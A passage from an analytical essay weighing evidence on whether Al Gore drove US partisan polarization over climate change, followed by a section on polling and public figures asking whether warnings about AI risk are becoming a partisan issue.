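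All of this treats correlations as causal. The estimates show how scepticism and coverage moved together, but the number of Democrats in the news each quarter was not randomly assigned. If something else explains the link, changing that number would not affect scepticism.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

The biggest problem for the claim about Gore is timing. The researchers say in their essay that the sustained increase in Democratic cues came as climate change was becoming a major issue in 2006. But in the data for the 2020 study, the sustained rise begins in 2008, when the film was two years old and Obama was running for president. In 2009, Democrats in Congress were trying to pass their cap-and-trade bill. The partisan gap in Gallup's polls also grew fastest between 2008 and 2010. If Republicans were reacting against Democrats, they were probably reacting more to Obama and the Democrats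 in Congress than to Gore.

Merkley and Stecula count all Democratic politicians together, so their estimates can't show whether Gore did more than other Democrats to make Republicans sceptical. He might well have, given how much Republicans disliked him, though a familiar cue may influence people less than a new one. The researchers have put their data online, so someone could count Gore separately and rerun the analysis.

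The study also doesn't control for a general trend over time. Between 2001 and 2014, Republicans became more sceptical and Democrats became more prominent in climate news. Any two things that rise for 14 years will look related, even if they aren't. Smartphone ownership also rose, and it would probably correlate with Republican scepticism about as well.

The Granger test doesn't get rid of this problem. Sales of Christmas cards predict Christmas without causing it. Similarly, something else could have put Democrats in the news quickly and changed Republican opinion more slowly. The cap-and-trade fight is an obvious candidate. Newspapers would have quoted the bill's Democratic sponsors as soon as they introduced it, while opponents needed months to turn Republican voters against it. News coverage of Democrats would then predict Republican scepticism even if the sponsors' statements changed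 no Republican's mind.

There isn't much data to separate these possibilities. Fourteen years of quarterly readings give only 56 data points, and the yearly series has 29. Several of the estimates are close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, which chance alone would cross about one time in 20. A result like this can easily appear in some reasonable versions of an analysis and not in others.

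The choice of newspapers also matters, because most Americans still got their news from television, according to a 2012 paper by Mayer for the Shorenstein Center, a press research centre at Harvard. Using two newspapers to represent all news outlets is reasonable if the others followed the same stories, but Mayer found that they didn't always. The three networks gave climate change much more time in 2007 than in 2009, when world leaders were discussing what to do about it. Fox kept running stories that called climate change a hoax, and at the end of 2009 it covered "Climategate", a controversy over emails taken from climate scientists.

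If more attention on television reduces scepticism, as Mayer's estimates suggest, less attention should increase it, even without a backlash against anyone. That could explain part of the general decline in worry after 2007, which was about the same size in both parties. It can't explain why Republicans stopped believing that warming had begun while Democrats didn't.

### An experiment in 2019

The researchers also ran an experiment in 2019 to get better evidence of cause and effect. They recruited 2,970 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to six groups that saw different cues about where politicians stood on climate science. Any difference between the groups would therefore have to come from the cues or from luck.

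Strong Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim about Gore depends on this kind of backlash, but the effect is small, much like the effect of the speaker's party on Republicans in the geoengineering experiment.

The effect is also uncertain because the sample included few strong Republicans. Each of the six groups had about 495 people, so if one person in six was a strong Republican, each group had only about 80. If their answers varied by a typical amount, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be around 0.08, which is larger than the effect. Using other information about the participants could have narrowed that margin, but the result would still need checking with a bigger sample before anyone relied on it.

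People who do paid tasks online are also younger and more liberal on average than the rest of the country, so the Republicans among them may be unusual. By 2019 the parties had been far apart on climate change for a decade. Republicans may have reacted less than they would have in 2006 because they had already heard similar messages. Or they may have reacted more because they had come to see climate change as a Democratic issue. Druckman and his colleagues found that party cues matter more when people see the parties as far apart, which suggests that an experiment in 2019 would overstate the effect of Gore's name in 2006.

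A cue that the two parties agreed on climate science did not polarize participants. So disagreement between politicians seems to matter, not just the presence of Democrats. But participants were told plainly where politicians stood, while Republican voters in 2008 had to work it out from conflicting signals from McCain and Inhofe.

### What other researchers have found

A separate team has confirmed part of the account. Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, used computers to analyse all the climate articles in major American newspapers. They found that politicians appeared more often over time and scientists less often, and that the language around Democrats and Republicans became increasingly different. According to the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020), the researchers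 think this has likely helped to polarize the public, though this is an inference because analysing articles can't show how readers reacted.

Chinn and her colleagues support the claim that Republicans who followed the news saw more and more politicians in it. Their other finding is slightly awkward for Merkley and Stecula, because if the parties' language was growing steadily further apart, Republicans may have been sending a clearer signal of their own than a count of outright denials suggests. A Republican senator who talks only about the cost of energy hasn't denied anything, but his voters can probably tell what he thinks of the Democrats' plans.

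The best independent evidence that politicians and commentators shape Republican views on the climate comes from a comparison with evolution. Scientists overwhelmingly accept both evolution and human-caused warming, and many conservatives reject both. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change, but had no effect on their views of evolution. So their doubts about the climate probably come in large part from what they hear in the news, rather than from a general distrust of science.

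Tesler's finding fits a backlash against Democrats, but it would fit equally well if conservatives were listening to other conservatives. Brulle, who mostly blames an organised movement against climate action, could accept everything in Tesler's paper without blaming Democrats at all.

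## What else could have split the parties?

The sociologist Robert Brulle says his work should "close down forever" the idea that Gore caused the split, but he was referring to a study of national opinion. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain why Americans' concern about the climate rose until 2007 and then fell. They found good evidence that the film made the country as a whole more worried, but a national average can't show whether the parties moved apart. Events that began before the film, and comparisons with other issues and countries, give better reasons to doubt that Gore caused the split.

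### What Brulle's team measured

The researchers combined 74 surveys into 36 quarterly scores for public concern from 2002 through 2010. They used the same method as Merkley and Stecula. The questions covered how much people worried about global warming, how serious they thought it was, how soon they expected its effects and whether the news exaggerated it.

They then looked for things that rose and fell with the score: the weather, scientific reports, news coverage, campaigning, politicians' behaviour, the economy, and deaths in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. To measure the film's prominence, they counted how often the New York Times mentioned it. To measure politicians' behaviour, they counted statements about climate change in congressional press releases and scored members' votes with ratings from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

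Concern was higher when the New York Times mentioned the film more often. If there were no real link, a result that strong would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Brulle told Breslow that the film worked by getting the news media to cover climate change and that the number of people in cinemas didn't matter much, which fits the small cinema audience. Brulle and Jenkins describe the boost as strong but lasting only about a year.

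The two largest effects on concern about climate change came from Congress. The Journalist's Resource reports that concern rose when Democrats in Congress made more statements calling for action, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Bad weather made no difference, and a major scientific report raised the concern score by only about 2.5 points. Unemployment and war deaths lowered the score. Together, these factors accounted for nearly 80% of the changes in concern.

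That 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had about 20 measures to choose from and only 36 quarters to explain. Two of the researchers later extended the analysis to the end of 2013. Politicians' signals and the economy still mattered, and news coverage still largely followed from both, but the weather now mattered too. The researchers warned that they probably had too many variables for so few quarters, and called their conclusions tentative. The link between the film and national concern is probably real, since so many people heard about the film in 2006 and 2007, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

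Brulle and his colleagues also counted the film as campaigning, in the same category as articles in environmental and conservative magazines. They measured politicians' signals only in Congress, which Gore had left in 1993, so they didn't include the most famous politician on the subject. Yet when Brulle explained elite cues to Breslow, his examples were people who hear the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh call climate change a hoax and believe him, and people who believe Gore. This explanation is fairly close to what Gore's critics say about him.

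### Why a national average can't settle it

Suppose Democrats, independents and Republicans are groups of equal size, and 50%, 40% and 30% of them, respectively, worry about the climate. A film comes out, and the national share who worry rises by five points. The table shows three ways that could happen.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | National average | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
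| Before the film | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone moves together | 55 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| The parties move apart | 65 | 45 | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| The parties move closer | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

If concern rises 15 points among Democrats and five among independents but falls five among Republicans, the national average rises by five and the gap between the parties widens by 20. Someone who had only the national average would see the rise but not the wider gap. The film could therefore have raised national concern, as Brulle found, while also splitting the country, which he says he has ruled out.

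Romm goes further than Brulle and writes that the study confirms Gore raised concern across the ideological spectrum. But Brulle and his colleagues didn't separate liberals from conservatives, so they couldn't have confirmed this. Their result is evidence against a very large backlash. If the Republicans who turned against the issue had outnumbered the people who took it up, national concern would have fallen while the film was in the news.

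Two of the original researchers later studied the parties separately. *A Macro Political Examination of the Partisan and Ideological Divide*, by Huxster, Carmichael and Brulle, tested whether the parties were what political scientists call parallel publics, groups whose opinions start in different places but rise and fall together. It found that between 2001 and 2013 the parties did not move in parallel, and that left and right became more polarized. A national average is least useful for studying the gap when this happens.

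The same three researchers also compared news coverage with changes in each party's concern between 2001 and 2014. When the New York Times ran more climate stories, Democrats became more concerned and Republicans' concern didn't change. When the three main television networks ran more, Republicans became more concerned and Democrats' concern didn't change. When Limbaugh talked about climate change more, Republicans became less concerned.

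If the film worked mainly through news coverage, as Brulle thinks, its effect on the gap would depend on where people heard about it. Coverage in the New York Times would have widened the gap by raising concern among Democrats alone, and coverage on the networks would have narrowed it. The researchers didn't measure the film or Gore separately this time, and they had only 54 quarters of data, so no single result deserves much weight. Still, the results suggest that the film's coverage could have either widened or narrowed the gap.

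### What was already dividing the parties

Organised opposition to climate policy long predates the film. Antonio and Brulle, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, date the campaign to discredit climate science to 1989, when the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published its first report disputing the science. They see the campaign as part of an older fight over regulation. In the 1970s, landowners and businesses in western states rebelled against federal environmental rules, and President Reagan then appointed opponents of those rules to run the agencies enforcing them. On this account, Republican politicians and the industries that supported them would have opposed limits on emissions whoever proposed them.

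This explanation fits the politicians better than the voters. In Gallup's 1990 poll, Guber found that Republicans and Democrats worried almost equally about global warming and five other environmental problems. As late as 1997, they were about equally likely to think that warming had begun. So eight years of organised efforts to spread doubt had hardly divided the public. Tesler found that in the 1990s, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. The think tanks probably needed politicians and broadcasters to take their message to ordinary Republicans.

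Tesler's finding also counts against blaming Gore. Conservatives who followed politics closely must have known the vice president's views on climate change, yet for at least part of the decade those views didn't put them off the science. Bob Inglis says they put him off, but he may have been unusual at the time.

The first sign of a split among voters came with the Kyoto treaty in 1997. No senator had voted against the resolution opposing a one-sided agreement, but the issue became more partisan when Clinton signed the treaty and Bush rejected it in 2001. The dispute over Kyoto is a strong alternative explanation to the film, but a much weaker alternative to Gore's influence, because he had championed the treaty.

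Members of Congress were also moving apart in how they talked about the climate. *'Time to Wake Up'* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2020) used a computer to sort 2,727 speeches from the Congressional Record into 18 topics, by which words tended to appear together. In 1996 the parties gave similar attention to the topics that later divided them most. They began to diverge around then, about ten years before the film. Over the next 20 years, Democrats talked more and more about extreme weather, public health and jobs in clean energy, while Republicans concentrated on the costs of regulation, the need for fossil fuels and doubts about the science.

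Two Republican exceptions were Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett, congressmen from Maryland, a state at risk from rising seas. They gave speeches about the science much as Democrats did. A Republican voter who heard only Gilchrest would have had no reason to think climate change was a Democratic issue.

Voters seem to pay attention to their own representatives. Between 2008 and 2011, people's views on climate change shifted in the same direction as the voting record of their member of Congress, according to a study summarised by NCEL, an association of state legislators who work on environmental policy. The researchers concluded that signals from politicians explain the fall in concern better than the recession does. But representatives also follow their voters, so some of the influence probably ran the other way.

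The recession is a poor explanation for the partisan gap. It hit both Democrats and Republicans, and should have made both less interested in a distant problem. It could have widened the gap only if Republicans were more open to the argument that climate policy would eliminate jobs, and that explanation would still depend on what politicians and broadcasters were telling them.

### The fight under Obama

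The parties moved apart fastest between 2008 and 2010, when Congress came closest to limiting emissions. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Brulle and Jenkins write that public concern rose briefly during the push in the House, then fell sharply once Republicans and conservative groups began an all-out campaign against the Senate's version. According to The Journalist's Resource, Republican votes against environmental measures rose steadily from 2008 to a record high in 2010.

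Antonio and Brulle cite Pew polls showing that between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of people who saw solid evidence of warming fell by 28 points among moderate and liberal Republicans, more than among conservative Republicans or Democrats. It fell by 22 points among independents. Moderates are a minority of Republicans, so the margin of error on their figure is probably more than ten points, but a fall of 28 is far too large to be chance. Moderates had already had two years to react to the film before the fall began, and any delayed reaction should have been strongest among conservatives, who liked Gore least.

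John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, also supported emissions trading. He had introduced a cap-and-trade bill in the Senate with the Democrat Joe Lieberman in 2003, and he campaigned for president on a similar plan. Two years after the film, Republican voters chose a candidate who agreed with Gore on the main policy, though mostly for other reasons and, for many conservatives, reluctantly. But if the film had made climate policy unacceptable to Republicans, McCain's rivals should have been able to use his position to stop him. According to PBS Frontline's *Climate of Doubt* (2012), politicians from both parties seemed ready to act in 2008, but four years later they either ignored the issue or proclaimed their scepticism. McCain opposed the House bill in 2009.

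Democrats did little to defend cap-and-trade. In June 2008, with petrol close to $4 a gallon, the Senate debated a bill that Lieberman had written with John Warner, a Republican from Virginia. That week had the largest burst of climate speeches in the 20 years that Guber and colleagues studied, but Democrats were largely silent. Many of them didn't want to defend higher energy bills to their constituents. Their opponents did most of the talking, so voters who followed the debate heard much more about the cost of the policy than about climate change.

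The fight over legislation explains the timing of the later split better than the film does, but it can't explain the earlier split, because the gap had already grown by about 14 points between 2001 and 2008. McCain's 2003 bill attracted little public attention, so Bush's rejection of Kyoto and the parties' slow divergence in Congress probably contributed more to the early growth.

### Other issues, where Gore was less important

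If Gore was the main cause, the parties should have split over climate change and stayed together on issues he talked about less. Guber tested something like this with Gallup's polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. She added up each person's answers on how much they worried about six environmental problems, for a total between 0 and 18. The problems were global warming, air pollution, the loss of rainforests, toxic waste in soil and water, polluted drinking water, and polluted rivers and lakes. She estimated how much higher a liberal Democrat would score than a conservative Republican of the same age, sex, race, income and education.

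| Year | Extra worry of a liberal Democrat (0 to 18 scale) | Share of differences between people explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 2000 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 2010 | 4.5 | 16% |

The difference between the parties doubled in the ten years before 2000, while the film was still a slide show, and doubled again in the next ten. By 2000, Republicans already worried less than Democrats about several of the problems, and by 2010 the gap had widened on all of them. Few people blame *An Inconvenient Truth* for disagreements over toxic waste. Guber concludes that politics now affects people's concern for the environment in general.

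This comparison is good but not perfect. Global warming is one of the six problems, and the parties differed most on it, so it accounts for some of the increase. Gore was also the country's leading voice on the environment as a whole, so people who came to dislike environmentalism because of him might have worried less about rivers too. That would be a reason to blame Gore for the wider split, but it would have to be for what he did in the 1990s, since much of the change came before 2000.

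The parties were also dividing on subjects unrelated to the environment. Guber cites research finding that Democrats and Republicans in Congress were further apart than at any time since the 1920s, and other researchers think this helped voters sort themselves into the party that matched their views. The climate gap would therefore probably have grown somewhat even without a cause specific to climate change.

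But general polarization doesn't explain why the climate gap became so large. In 2010 Gallup asked the same people how much they worried about nearly a dozen national problems, including the economy, terrorism, unemployment and health care. The parties differed more on the quality of the environment than on any of the others, though illegal immigration came close. They differed even more on global warming. The gap on worry about the cost of health care was smaller, even though Obama signed his health care law that year after a bitter fight. Guber had these answers for only one year, so she couldn't show how quickly each gap had grown. Still, something particular to the environment probably widened the gap. Gore is one possible cause, and the cost of climate policy to large industries and the cap-and-trade bill are others.

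Tesler's comparison with evolution narrows the list a little, because it suggests that conservatives' doubts about climate change depend on what they hear in the news. His survey experiment also suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not change their views on evolution. If Republican voters' doubts about warming come mainly from what Republican politicians say, those voters would still have heard the message that influenced them most even if Gore had been much less prominent.

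### Other countries, where Gore was a foreigner

The United States is unusually divided over climate change. Antonio and Brulle cite a Pew survey in which the share calling global warming a very serious problem was 30 points higher among American liberals than among conservatives, a much wider gap than in the European countries surveyed. Tesler found that the United States was the only country where greater interest in politics went with both more scepticism among conservatives and more conviction among liberals. In Zaller's model, that would mean American politicians were sending clearer partisan signals about the climate than politicians elsewhere.

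An Inconvenient Truth earned about half of its cinema revenue outside the United States, including in Europe, but it doesn't seem to have split other countries to the same degree. This suggests that the film's content wasn't the problem. Gore himself could still have been, because Europeans had never voted against him. If his party put Republicans off, the split should be largest in the United States. But the United States also differs from Europe in its conservative talk radio, well-funded think tanks and large oil and coal industries, which could also explain the larger split.

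Australia and Canada are closer comparisons because they also produce large amounts of fossil fuel and have conservative parties that are sympathetic to the industry. Both split over climate policy, although neither had a figure like Gore. In December 2009 the MPs of Australia's main conservative party, the Liberals, replaced their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, by a single vote, largely because he had supported the Labor government's emissions trading plan. His successor, Tony Abbott, won the 2013 election promising to abolish the country's carbon price, which he did the next year. In Canada, the centre-left Liberals lost the 2008 election after campaigning for a carbon tax, and the Conservative government announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from Kyoto. In both countries, conservative voters tend to worry less about the climate than left-wing voters.

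Gore was therefore not necessary for a split of this kind, but Australia and Canada both had party leaders who made climate change their cause. Before he became Australia's prime minister in 2007, Kevin Rudd called it the great moral challenge of his generation. Stéphane Dion, who led Canada's Liberals in 2008, was a former environment minister who had named his dog after the Kyoto Protocol. The two cases suggest that a country tends to divide when one major party takes up climate policy and a large industry stands to lose by it. They don't show whether the division would have been as large if the most prominent advocates had come from outside politics or from both parties, because that didn't happen in either country.

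The timing in Australia is also suggestive. The conservative parties there promised emissions trading in the 2007 election, then turned against it within about two years. American Republicans made almost the same change, from McCain's support for emissions trading in his 2008 campaign to near-unanimous opposition by 2010. In both countries the change came when a government of the other party was trying to pass it into law.

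### Did Gore provoke the attack?

Gore may have contributed to the split without putting off any voters directly. Brulle and Jenkins write that after the film "made its splash", Republicans started a "drum-beat of agitation" in 2007 that questioned how serious climate change was, and that public concern then declined. If the film provoked these attacks and the attacks persuaded Republican voters, Gore was an indirect cause. It is strange that Brulle wrote this in the same year he told Romm the idea was closed.

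The main problem with the direct route is that few Republicans saw the film. The indirect route only requires that their politicians and broadcasters were reacting to it every day, and Fox's coverage of Gore in 2007 suggests that many were. PBS Frontline says that the film made Gore the public face of the cause, so the backlash quickly became personal. Guber thinks that campaigns to draw attention to an issue often provoke opposition unintentionally, and finds it tempting to conclude that activists such as Gore emboldened their opponents.

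Republicans had several other reasons to step up their attacks in 2007. Democrats took control of both houses of Congress that January, after an election that was mostly about the Iraq war, and replaced Senator Inhofe as chairman of the committee that handled climate bills. In April the Supreme Court ruled that the government could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, so opponents could no longer assume that inaction by Congress would prevent regulation. The IPCC was also publishing its latest assessment. Any of these would have alarmed companies that sold coal and oil.

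Republicans also had their arguments before the film came out. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo on how to talk about the environment, advising Republican candidates to stress that the science was uncertain. In 2003 Inhofe suggested in a Senate speech that global warming was a hoax. Gore gave Republicans a familiar person to use these arguments against.

Guber and her colleagues found that members of Congress spoke about the climate most when there was a bill to debate, and that the bills produced larger peaks than anything in the news. This suggests that Republicans would have attacked whenever a serious bill reached the floor. The film may have brought that moment forward. Some environmentalists pushed for the 2008 bill because they thought the country had reached a tipping point, and Gore's success was one reason to think so. But senators had already voted on McCain's bill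 three years before the film, so another attempt would have come fairly soon even without the film.

It is also unclear how much Gore's party helped provoke the attack. A film by a retired general that won an Oscar, raised national concern and encouraged Congress to limit emissions would have threatened the same companies. They would have had good reason to fight back, though they would have found it harder to dismiss him as a Democrat. So if Gore provoked the attack, he did so partly because he was effective and only partly because of who he was. We can't tell from the polls and speeches how much each mattered.

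From the dates, I think most of the attack was coming anyway, and Gore affected when it started and how personal it became. That could still have widened the gap between the parties, because Republicans who disliked Gore found it easier to believe people who were attacking him.

### How the three claims hold up

The film did not start the split, and Gore probably didn't either. When the film opened, the parties were already 25 points apart on whether warming had begun, and similar splits developed in Australia and Canada without him. The best remaining argument that he started it is that the first signs of division among voters appeared during the campaign for the Kyoto treaty, which he was promoting. He may have contributed to that division, but so did Clinton and the treaty's opponents, and polls can't show how much each was to blame.

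Gore probably widened the split, but the effect was probably small. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who told Gallup that warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the Republican share fell by only six. Most of the widening in that decade therefore came from Democrats becoming convinced, and Gore was well placed to help persuade them. He could also have made the Republican attack come sooner. An effect of a few points would fit the polls, the news estimates and the experiments, though none of them rules out an effect of zero. An effect of more than about ten points would be hard to reconcile with how much of the split came before the film or during the fight under Obama.

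The claim that Gore was a convenient target is the closest to the truth, especially after 2008. Republican politicians had been moving away from climate policy since the 1990s, the industries that opposed it had money and arguments ready, and the largest changes in Republican opinion came during a fight over a bill. But no one has shown that Gore made no difference. The partisan gap on climate change is wider in the United States than in comparable countries, and wider than the gap on almost any other American issue, so something peculiar to the American climate debate may have contributed. One obvious possibility is that the best-known advocate for climate action was a former Democratic nominee.

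## Has warning about AI taken on a party identity in the United States?

Warning about AI has taken on only a little party identity in the United States so far. Republicans were the more worried party until 2025 and Democrats overtook them in 2026, but on most questions the parties still differ by about ten points or less. Large majorities of both want the government to keep AI under control, and the people who warn about the worst outcomes come from the left, the right and outside politics. The AI industry has taken on a party identity faster than its critics have. Its biggest donors mostly backed Republicans in the November 2026 midterm elections, and many Democrats campaigned against those donors.

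### How the parties changed places

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the first year 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the two parties were equally concerned, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

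Other pollsters have asked about speed, danger and regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) describe their own University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. RCR Wireless News' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) covers a University of Maryland poll. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* covers a poll commissioned by Demand Progress, a campaign group that favours regulation. The most recent poll on regulation is in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

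The table shortens the question wording. Pew groups independents with the party they lean towards. A positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Question, and the answer counted | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? (More concerned) | Pew, 2021 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
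| Same question | Pew, 2022 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| Same question | Pew, 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| Same question | Pew, 2024 | 46 | 55 | −9 |
| Same question | Pew, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| Same question | Pew, June 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 |
| What will AI do to the number of jobs over 20 years? (Fewer jobs) | Pew, 2024 | 58 | 70 | −12 |
| Same question | Pew, 2026 | 75 | 68 | +7 |
| How fast is AI developing? (Too fast) | AP-NORC, published October 2026 | about 75 | about 50 | about +25 |
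| Will AI threaten the future of humanity? (Yes) | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 60 | 53 | +7 |
| Should the government strictly regulate AI? (Yes) | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 66 | 54 | +12 |
| Should the government certify AI systems? (Yes) | Maryland, July–August 2025 | 81 | 84 | −3 |
| Should the government audit AI already in use? (Yes) | Maryland, July–August 2025 | 78 | 82 | −4 |
| Do large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy? (Yes) | Demand Progress, December 2025 | 81 | 74 | +7 |
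| What should regulation put first, the public interest or innovation? (Public interest) | Fox News, May 2026 | 83 | 77 | +6 |
| Should the US coordinate with other countries or act independently? (Coordinate) | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60 | about 40 | about +20 |

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI fell by ten points, while the share of Democrats rose by ten. The share of all adults was 52% in both years, so the national figure alone does not show this shift. Pew interviewed 5,023 people in June 2025. If its 2026 poll was about as large, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is around four points, and the Democrats' seven-point lead is probably real. That lead has grown by six points since 2025, but the margin of error on the change is about five points, so the growth is less certain.

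Concern changed mostly among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. It rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely changed. Committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics more closely than moderates, so in Zaller's model they would be the first to pick up a signal from their own side.

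Trump returned to office in January 2025 with the heads of several large technology companies at his inauguration, and his administration has opposed most new rules on AI. Liberals could have grown more worried about AI because of who was promoting it, without hearing from any scientist. But Republican concern had already fallen four points between 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so Trump's return can't explain all of the shift in opinion.

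Pew's seven-point gap is small next to the partisan gap on climate change. It falls between the gaps on whether warming had begun, which were four points in 1997 and 12 points in 2001. AP-NORC found a much larger gap of roughly 25 points when it asked whether AI is moving too fast, about the size of the climate gap when Gore's film opened. The date may explain some of the difference, since AP-NORC asked after a summer of AI-driven hacks and Pew asked before it. The wording probably matters too. Trump had been arguing publicly against slowing AI down, so asking whether it is moving too fast comes close to asking whether people agree with him.

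Neither party had a clear lead with voters on AI before the election. In a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage, even though 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Fear of losing control

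People can be more concerned than excited about AI for reasons unrelated to losing control of it, such as jobs or fake videos. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP that his first worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Many voters probably have both worries, and most polls don't separate them.

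The UMass poll comes closest to measuring fear of extinction by party. It found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. A seven-point gap could be chance in a poll of ordinary size, and some respondents may have been thinking of unemployment or disinformation. Nobody seems to have asked both parties the same question about extinction or loss of control year after year, as Pew has done with general concern. So it isn't possible to say whether the gap on that fear has been growing.

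In an AP-NORC poll about government priorities, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important to make sure that AI stays under human control. That goal is easy to support, and the parties differ more when a question involves a tradeoff. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, and they are less likely to think AI development is too fast.

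Democrats and Republicans also differ on working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other governments, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The poll interviewed about 1,000 voters, so the margin of error on a gap between the parties is at least seven points. The gap on coordination is therefore real, but the six-point gap on putting the public interest first may not be. The disagreement over coordination matters because people who fear extinction from AI often want an international agreement most of all.

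Republicans and Democrats are closest on domestic regulation. In the Maryland survey, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support having the government certify and audit AI systems. The UMass researchers expected a partisan divide on strict regulation and found a 12-point gap in the raw figures, but party identity no longer made a significant difference once they controlled for ideology, age, income and other characteristics.

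In the 2025 UMass poll on AI, party had no detectable effect after controlling for ideology. This is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it sounds. Most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology removes much of what people mean by a partisan gap. Still, the result differs from McCright and Dunlap's climate study, which also controlled for ideology but found that party had an effect that grew over the decade.

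People's views on regulation also depend on who would do it. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans told Pew they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults. A Democratic president could easily reverse that gap. Common Dreams reports that only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to put safety first.

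Politicians from both parties have also agreed at times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, after 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Such agreement may not last. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 on the terms it would accept in a climate treaty, and within months voters began to divide over the treaty that followed, the Kyoto Protocol.

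### Who gives the warnings

Merkley and Stecula counted how often Gore appeared in climate news. There seems to be no similar count for AI, and pollsters rarely ask the public about most of the people who warn about it. These people's own words and actions, and what their opponents say about them, are a better guide to which party, if any, voters would associate them with.

| Speaker | Part in the debate | Political position |
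|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | Left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers | Lives in Canada; on the left, and appeared with Bernie Sanders in 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Chairs the International AI Safety Report, written for governments | Canadian, with no American party |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers | Wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | No party; Yudkowsky leans libertarian; opponents call them doomers |
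| Max Tegmark, physicist | Runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks | No party; recruits supporters from left and right |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development | Supported Kamala Harris in 2024; Trump called his company "radical left" |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei's call | Former Democratic donor who gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration |
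| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Has warned about AI for over a decade; endorsed Amodei's call | One of the Republicans' largest donors |
| Bernie Sanders, senator | Wants a halt to new data centres | Independent who sits with the Democrats; democratic socialist |
| Josh Hawley, senator | Wrote a bill with a Democrat to make companies test advanced AI | Republican |
| Steve Bannon, broadcaster | Attacks AI companies on his *War Room* programme | Trump's former strategist, on the populist right |
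| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Signed a safety law for advanced AI in 2025, after vetoing a stricter one in 2024 | Democrat, often mentioned as a candidate for president |
| Pope Leo XIV | Calls for strong oversight of AI | American-born, with no party role |

None of the best-known people warning about AI combines Gore's fame, party history and devotion to a single cause. Sanders and Newsom are famous and clearly on the Democratic side, but most people know them for other things, and Sanders talks more about jobs and billionaires than about losing control of AI. Hinton and Bengio now talk about little else but belong to no American party. Musk is as famous and divisive as Gore ever was, but he is on the Republican side and sells the technology he warns about.

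The clearest attempt to bring left and right together was a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Hinton, Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed it. So did Bannon and Glenn Beck, the conservative host whom Bob Inglis once told his voters to turn off.

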